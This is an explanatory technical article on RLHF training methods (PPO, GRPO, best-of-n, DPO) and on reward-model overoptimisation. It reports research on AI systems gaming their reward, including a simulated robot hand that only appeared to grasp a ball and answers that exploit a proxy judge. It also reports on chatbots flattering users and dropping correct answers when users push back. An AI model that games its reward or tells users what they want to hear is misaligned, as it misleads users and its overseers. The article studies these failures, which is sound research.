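In the three-response example, the main model starts out identical to the reference model, so the penalty is zero. The average score is 0.7, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows, while A becomes rarer than in the reference model and receives a bonus. At the ideal solution for β = 1, the penalised reward of C is 2 − ln(0.53/0.20), or about 1.03, and A and B have the same penalised reward. Every advantage is then zero, so training stops changing the main model.

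Lambert explains that subtracting the usual reward makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. If the scores were 100, 101 and 102, a program that skipped this subtraction would make any response it sampled more likely, including the worst one. The errors would cancel only over a very large number of samples.

### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates the usual reward with a value model, an extra network that reads an unfinished response and predicts the penalised reward still to come. Because the value model makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage. If the prediction jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 after a sentence, the tokens in that sentence get most of the credit. PPO also subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one.

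Writing responses takes a lot of computing, so developers usually make between one and four updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the main model. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρ, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of

ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

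where A is the advantage, ε is a small number that developers choose, and the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the batch stops pushing it up once it passes 12%. If its advantage is negative, the batch stops pushing it down once it drops below 8%. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the main model, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole of training.

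Liu and colleagues list the amount of computation PPO needs among its main drawbacks. It requires running four networks: the main model, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which gives the value model little to learn from at earlier tokens.

### Comparing responses within a group

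*DeepSeekMath* introduced a simpler method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The main model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the value model's prediction. The advantage of a response is

(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

and every token in the response gets the same advantage. If four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but usually subtracts the KL penalty separately, after computing the advantages.

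The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question and scored them with a trained reward model, with β set to 0.04. The main model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The team also tried training in rounds, updating the reward model on the main model's latest responses and making the current main model the new reference. Because the reference changed each round, the penalty limited how far the main model could move in each round but not in total. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later described using GRPO to train a general-purpose model, and group-based methods have since become common.

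GRPO fits reward models well in that it uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are mostly what raters compare. Dividing by the standard deviation also means the scale of the scores no longer matters. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give exactly the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them very similar scores would no longer slow training as much.

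GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, GRPO still treats the highest-scoring one as a clear success. It doesn't rescale the KL penalty to match, so the penalty has relatively less effect on those prompts. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert shows that this makes its advantages the same, up to a constant factor, as those of RLOO, an older method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. But he notes that leaving out the division can weaken the signal from hard questions that only one or two responses get right.

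Two more recent variants change the clipping. In PPO and GRPO, a token whose ratio moves past the limit gets no further signal from that batch, which can slow the learning of rare but important tokens, such as the start of a key step in an argument. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the weight on each token but keeps every token in the update. Both came from organisations training very large models, where ratios for single tokens can be unstable. Neither requires anything more from the reward model than GRPO does.

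Lambert also reports that many developers have turned off the KL penalty when using automatic checks to train models to reason. Removing the penalty is easier to justify when a program compares each answer with a known solution. Learned reward models are still less reliable on unfamiliar responses, which was one of the original reasons for the penalty.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. In the three-response example, best-of-3 returns A only if all three samples are A, which happens with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. It returns B with probability 0.387 and C with probability 0.488. The average score is 1.36 and K is 0.36 nats, close to the ideal solution for β = 1, which has an average score of 1.35 and a K of 0.32 nats.

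The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula for K, let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher than a given response. If every individual response is very unlikely, picking the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n × u^(n−1). K is the average logarithm of this multiplier among the winners, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. K is about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so K grows slowly.

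Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper limit. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula keeps growing with n. They also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. For n = 16, the error is therefore below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Prompts that call for long answers normally meet this condition, but yes-or-no questions don't.

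Beirami and colleagues also proved that, by the reward model's own scores, the winner can beat a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The ordinary sample and the 16 candidates are all drawn from the same model, so the ordinary sample has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts the best-of-n multiplier, n × u^(n−1), which depends only on a response's rank, with the multiplier exp(r/β), which depends on the size of the scores. Best-of-n therefore needs a reward model that ranks responses correctly, while methods that aim for exp(r/β) also need the differences between scores to be the right size. The paper also notes that the best-of-n formula describes exactly what the method does, while algorithms such as PPO only approximate the ideal solution, and only if they run for long enough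 with a flexible enough main model.

| Method | Needs a value model | What matters in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | The gaps between scores, and a level that the value model can learn to predict |
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | No | The gaps between responses to the same prompt |
| GRPO, GSPO, CISPO | No | The relative size of those gaps, whatever their scale |
| Best-of-n | No | The order of the responses |

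The main disadvantage of best-of-n is the extra computation, since the model has to generate n responses to every request instead of one. Lambert notes that some expensive tiers of chat products use related techniques. Rejection sampling avoids repeating this computation for every request by fine-tuning the main model on the highest-scoring responses. Developers typically generate 10 to 30 responses per prompt for this fine-tuning, sometimes more. Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2.

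### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the ideal solution to remove the separate reward model from training. The rearranged formula gives the score of any response in terms of two probabilities and Z:

r(y) = β × ln(p_ideal(y) / p_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

Z is the part that nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels. The chance that response A beats response B becomes

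sigmoid(β × ln(p_ideal(A) / p_ref(A)) − β × ln(p_ideal(B) / p_ref(B)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces p_ideal with the main model's probabilities and trains the main model to predict the raters' choices. The loss for each comparison is the usual −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where the score r is β × ln(p_main/p_ref). Developers don't have to sample responses, train a value model or run a separate reward model.

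The three-response example confirms that this change preserves the differences between scores. With β at 1, response C has an implied score of ln(0.53/0.20), or 0.97, and response A has an implied score of ln(0.18/0.50), or −1.03. The difference is 2, the same as in the original scores.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in ordinary reward modelling, updates are larger when the human's choice was unexpected. When training starts, the main model is identical to the reference model, so every implied score is zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred.

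DPO therefore keeps the same objective and the same assumption about preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, its implied scores can represent any reward function, up to an arbitrary constant added to all scores for the same prompt. DPO also has the same problems with pooling raters' judgements.

In practice, training can make both responses less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The gap has widened by β × ln 5, so the loss is lower, but the main model is now half as likely to write the response that raters preferred. The missing 14 percentage points have gone to responses that no rater compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement. He says its practical effect isn't well understood, but that it may be one reason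 methods that sample new responses can do better.

### When a separate reward model is still worth having

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a review of later work, Lambert rates DPO and its variants slightly below reinforcement learning, including in studies that trained both on the same data. Developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is simple and quick to run. Lambert thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. For two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from one with 0.6 billion.

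A separate reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses and can't add any information about what raters want, so it is puzzling that it helps at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that it helps because, for many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A short rule can check a completed sudoku, for example, but filling one in takes much more work. A reward model can learn a simple rule of this kind from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among main models that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to find a good main model directly. The paper reports evidence for this explanation on problems where checking is easier than producing. Where the two are equally hard, the explanation gives no reason to expect a benefit.

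Another possible explanation is that a separate reward model can score responses written during training, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed collection of responses, often written by other models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separately trained preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implied scores did. It also describes an iterative form of DPO that uses this advantage. In each round, the current main model writes several responses to a prompt, the separate model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the main model on that pair. Developers can therefore use a separate reward model without reinforcement learning.

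In theory, neither DPO nor training a separate reward model is better in every case. According to Liu and colleagues, a separate reward model can have the advantage when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about raters are wrong, while DPO is most attractive when the main model is flexible enough to capture the preferences itself. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train against a reward model, also doesn't claim that training one first is always better. It points to the practical advantage that a separate reward model can be reused to score new responses. Developers can run it on prompts that no rater has seen, or use it for best-of-n without retraining the main model.

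## What happens when the score is pushed too far

The more developers train against a reward model, or select responses with it, the higher its average score usually rises. The responses often improve at first, then stop improving, and can end up worse than they were before training, a pattern called overoptimisation. Researchers can't detect this from the reward model's score, so they have to measure quality in some other way.

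Measuring quality with human raters is expensive because it takes many judgements to estimate the average at each stage of training, and researchers have to repeat the work for every reward model they want to compare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by running their experiment without human raters.

### A reward model in place of raters

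They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate real training, where people's preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

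Gao and colleagues then optimised a main model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose only at first, then levelled off and fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34).

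### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold reward. Both use d, the square root of K, because K grows roughly with the square of a small change to the main model. For best-of-n,

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning,

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gold reward here is the gain over the original main model, so it is zero when d is zero. The numbers a and b are fitted to the results separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gains.

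The best-of-n curve has a slope of a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. K is then 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach.

With the same made-up numbers, the curve is flat near its peak. Best-of-16 gains 0.99, or 79% of the maximum, and drawing 60,000 samples, which is well past the peak, still gains 1.16. In this example, a developer who draws far too many samples wastes a lot of computing but loses little quality.

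For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × ln d − b. It reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.7. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. Reducing b by one-fifth therefore raises the peak gold reward by about a third, but reaching it takes nearly three times as many nats.

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope becomes infinite there. The researchers tried versions without this flaw, but those versions fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed an extra adjustable number.

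Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than its fit to the earlier results, which it was chosen to match. They were less successful in fitting the proxy score itself, which rose roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to fit.

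### What changes the curves

With larger proxies, quality peaked higher and began to fall only after more optimisation. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, and only b changed, falling as the proxies grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 on unseen comparisons, close to the 0.693 that comes from guessing, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

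A main model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the main model's size has little effect on where the peak falls or how large the gap is.

Using a KL penalty is standard practice, but in these experiments the gold reward depended only on how far the main model had moved, whatever the value of β. A larger β made training settle at a smaller K, much like stopping the run early. At any given K, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their other training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

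Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and more to reach the point of overoptimisation. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods because a main model can increase it by changing its choice of synonyms, without affecting either score, while a small change in the right place can greatly alter the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

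### Why quality falls

Random error in the proxy can explain why quality rises less than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Among responses with a given proxy score,

expected quality = proxy score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

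If quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, the expected quality of a response is half its proxy score. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. Quality rises only half as much as the proxy score, but choosing from more responses still improves it. A fall in gold reward must therefore come from errors of another kind.

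Gao and colleagues discuss the possibilities using four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks lucky errors | Of two equally good answers, the one that the proxy happens to overrate wins |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches responses unlike the training data, where the proxy's pattern no longer holds | Longer answers were better up to 300 words, so the proxy gives even higher scores at 2,000 |
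| Causal | The proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, so training adds words but no information |
| Adversarial | The main model actively manipulates the proxy | An answer contains text designed to sway the judge |

They expect extremal effects to account for most of the fall. A simple example shows how these effects could produce a curve like theirs. Suppose adding x hundred words to an answer changes its true quality by x − 0.2x². In the training data, answers differ by less than a hundred words, and the longer one is nearly always better, so the proxy learns to give about a point for every extra hundred words. True quality peaks at 250 extra words, and at 600 the answer is 1.2 points worse than the original. The proxy score keeps rising because the training data contained no comparison that could have corrected it.

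Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to produce adversarial effects, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could. The next section covers evidence that some later models can produce these effects.

Whether quality eventually falls under a flawed scoring system depends on how the scoring errors relate to quality and how common very large errors are. If a score's only flaw is independent, normally distributed error, selecting for high scores never lowers expected quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), therefore goes too far when it describes an eventual drop in quality as a structural guarantee for any flawed scoring system.

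### When very large errors are common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Wealth, for example, has a heavy tail, while adult height has a light one.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a main model can achieve any average proxy score, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. For example, if the chance of an error larger than t points is 1/t³, an error above 1,000 points occurs once in a billion responses. The main model could be changed to give such a response once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy score by more than a point, while K, the main model's KL divergence from the reference model,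 would be only about 0.013 nats. If the main model instead gave responses with errors above a million points once in a million times, the average would still rise by more than a point, and K would fall to about 0.00003 nats.

This doesn't work with normally distributed errors. Extreme values become rare so quickly that the same change would require roughly t/2 nats, and more extreme responses would require more.

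Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart because the proxy score can be enormous while almost every response is the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it stays small when the main model has barely changed. Their proof shows that such main models exist, but not that training would find them. They think it more likely that K and the proxy score would both grow during training, in which case quality could still improve. They are more worried about methods that hold K at a fixed target. When the proxy score is already very high, training can raise it further at the same K by making the rare overrated responses more extreme and letting the ordinary ones get worse.

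They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

Researchers examined how scores were distributed in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences also found no easy way to exploit the reward model. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

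If these tests are representative, heavy tails probably didn't cause the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors aren't independent of quality, and that the features a proxy overrates also make responses worse. The ever-longer answer is an example. But Kwa and colleagues couldn't search every possible response, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

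Selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality if the reward model's errors depend on how good the response is, even when those errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. A very high score is then much more likely to come from an overrated middling response than from an exceptional one, so stricter selection soon stops finding better responses.

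### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more data helps, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. On their account, the best achievable gain in true quality grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons. If K is smaller than ln M, the main model hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If K is larger, the comparisons have run out of information, and moving further gives no additional benefit.

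The proof uses a simplified setting with a large pool of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these responses are relevant to a given prompt. The developer sees the M comparisons and then chooses a relevant response.

The first step bounds the gain from moving K nats. A standard inequality relating averages to KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

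The second step shows how the amount of data limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so can expect only average quality from it. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected quality of the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, and here it is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

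A developer can get close to these limits by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which gives a complete ranking with no more than M comparisons. The developer then chooses the highest-ranked relevant response or, if K is small, the best of a few relevant ones picked at random. With plenty of data, this achieves at least about 71% of the upper bound. If raters make random mistakes, the developer can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the mistakes average out as M grows.

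Adding data raises the limit set by the data very slowly, because that limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Squaring M, say from 1,000 to a million, doubles ln M and raises the limit by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by about 3%. The formula also suggests that K should grow in line with ln M, which for best-of-n means increasing n roughly in proportion to M. It doesn't give a usable value for K or n, since nobody knows p for a real dataset.

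Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from up to 1,000 prompts, then used them to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any value of n. They repeated the analysis with the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. In some tests they also changed about a third of the labels at random.

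The curve a + b√(ln M) fitted well across ten settings, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) between about 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, its R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve based on √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. But a curve based on ln M reached 0.990 there, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the √(ln M) curve did. The evidence for √(ln M) is stronger for the larger proxies with perfect labels, where statistical tests favoured it.

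The experiment supports steeply diminishing returns much more clearly than it supports the exact formula. Each fit used only ten proxies, and the curve included a free constant, so the measured gains need not rise by 41% when M is squared. The proof also assumes that every pair in a small set is compared, while each response in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. The gold scores for individual prompts weren't quite normally distributed either, but the formula still fitted.

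The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. It assumes a developer who uses the comparisons as well as possible, for whom excess optimisation brings no benefit but does no harm. A real proxy can give high scores to poor responses of kinds that its training data didn't cover.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it never queries a reward model on new responses. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same implied scores. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat ones written by people.

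As K increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When β was low enough to let the main model move far, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it declined little or not at all.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Both curves rise and then fall, and these results don't favour one formula over the other.

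Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss not determining how much probability the main model gives to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which the rater preferred A to B and one in which the rater preferred B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the implied scores of A and B are equal. This is true if the main model gives A and B half the probability each, but also if it gives them equally small probabilities and nearly always writes C, which no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to responses like C without raising the loss. All three methods did this in a small simulated example.

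Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores on the training data was clearly related to the win rate, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the decline. A version of DPO with a penalty for long summaries still overoptimised, and at small values of K it did worse than the ordinary version.

### Tests with people

A few experiments have measured the same pattern with human judges. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained several main models against an early reward model, using different values of β. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to raters' preferences. The researchers described summaries from the most heavily optimised model, at a K of about 250, as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

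Their raters' judgments also support a later finding from gold models. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average proxy score, the raters judged the summaries to be of similar quality, even though PPO had moved much further from the reference model.

*AlpacaFarm* reports a rise and fall in human preference for answers to general instructions. People preferred the best of 16 responses to those of an OpenAI model 51% of the time and the best of 1,024 responses 50.7% of the time, so generating 64 times as many samples brought no improvement.

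In the same experiment, using a single GPT-4 prompt in place of human raters hid the problem. When GPT-4 supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human judges, PPO did better. Low agreement with people doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters slightly more often than another human rater did. But GPT-4 was much more consistent than people, and the researchers suspect that the variation in human labels makes the reward model worse, which causes win rates to fall sooner. Win rates also fell when the simulated raters used varied prompts and made random mistakes.

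*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar example with feedback from users instead of hired raters. A chatbot was trained partly to raise the predicted chance that a user would respond with a "Love" reaction. Messages that said goodbye affectionately had often received such reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when training gave this signal a moderate weight, and to 2.8% with a heavier weight. Only the version trained with the heavier weight began repeating the word within a single response. Although the percentages are small, training had amplified a feature associated with approval.

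### What a gold model can show about people

The human results suggest that the rise and fall isn't an artefact of gold models. Gold models are also useful for controlled experiments, because researchers can change the size of the proxy or the number of comparisons it is trained on, keep everything else fixed, and measure the outcome thousands of times. Doing this with human raters would be too expensive.

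Gao and colleagues' results are of limited use for predicting when quality will peak for people. Their gold model, which stood in for human raters, gave perfectly consistent labels. Human labels vary, which may make quality peak earlier. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models and may have shared some errors. If both overrate the same kind of answer, training can exploit that flaw while the gold reward keeps rising, which makes the proxy look safer than it is.

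For example, the winning answer to the riddle about holes and water at n = 30,000 was that a pothole is a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the response had improved by the experiment's standard, although most people would say it had got worse.

Gao and colleagues regard a different omission as the main limitation of their study. A gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment covers the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The second gap appeared in an early experiment at OpenAI, where a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to only appear to grasp a ball. The raters had approved of what they saw, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

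## How models learn to flatter users and please graders

Like the simulated robot hand, a chatbot can win approval it hasn't earned. It can do this through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers have traced this bias from raters' choices, through the reward model, to the main model's answers.

### Raters who prefer agreement

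Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that RLHF made language models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did this more. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause. They tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. The chatbots reviewed a text more favourably when the user claimed to have written it, and dropped correct answers when the user expressed doubt. They were also more likely to give answers the user had hinted at, and they repeated the user's mistakes.

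The researchers then examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake. The rater may know that the user is wrong but find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive, or may share the mistake and think the response is correct. The second problem should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as Meta's raters did for Llama 2. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that giving the two jobs to different people would produce less sycophantic reward models, but they haven't tested this.

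### When training makes agreement more common

A biased reward model doesn't always make the main model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when it does, for the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the reference model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The share of agreeing responses therefore becomes

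p × m_agree / (p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct)

where p is the reference model's share of agreeing responses, m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m_correct is the same average over the correcting ones. The share rises if m_agree is larger than m_correct and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses agree with the false belief, and each of these scores 1 while each correction scores 0. With β at 1, m_agree is 2.72 and m_correct is 1, so the new share of agreeing responses is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70), or 54%. If they instead scored one point lower than the corrections, their share would fall to 14%.

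| Agreeing share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident enough in its knowledge that it hardly ever agrees with the mistake. This protection depends on how hard developers optimise, as the second row of the table shows. With β at 1, a model that starts out agreeing with the mistake 1% of the time stays mostly honest, but with β at 0.1, the same one-point advantage makes it agree almost every time.

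The condition is harder to apply when scores vary within each group, as real scores do. When optimisation is light (β is large), only the two average scores matter. As β shrinks, exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional responses can determine whether agreement becomes more common. For example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. With β at 5, agreement's share of responses rises from 30% to 31%. With β at 1, it falls to 7% because the corrections that score 5 receive most of the weight. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing responses have very high scores. A developer who tests a lightly trained model may therefore see sycophancy rise when heavier training would reduce it, or fall when heavier training would increase it.

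Best-of-n follows a similar rule based on rank. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average value of u^(n−1) than other responses, where u is the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher than a given response. For large n, only responses near the top of the ranking have much effect on this average.

### How raters' choices create the tilt

A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and raters who fit the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing response's average score advantage equals the average log-odds that raters prefer it. The log-odds of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50%.

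This average can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each ordinary response and −4.6 for the bad one, which average about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower than corrections on average.

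The bias also differs from a political or factual leaning. A reward model can favour agreement both with a user who says a policy works and with one who says it fails. Adding more comparisons from people on both sides of the debate wouldn't correct this, because the model has learned to favour whichever view appears in the prompt.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions with a user's opinion added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it does. In other prompts, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with open reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

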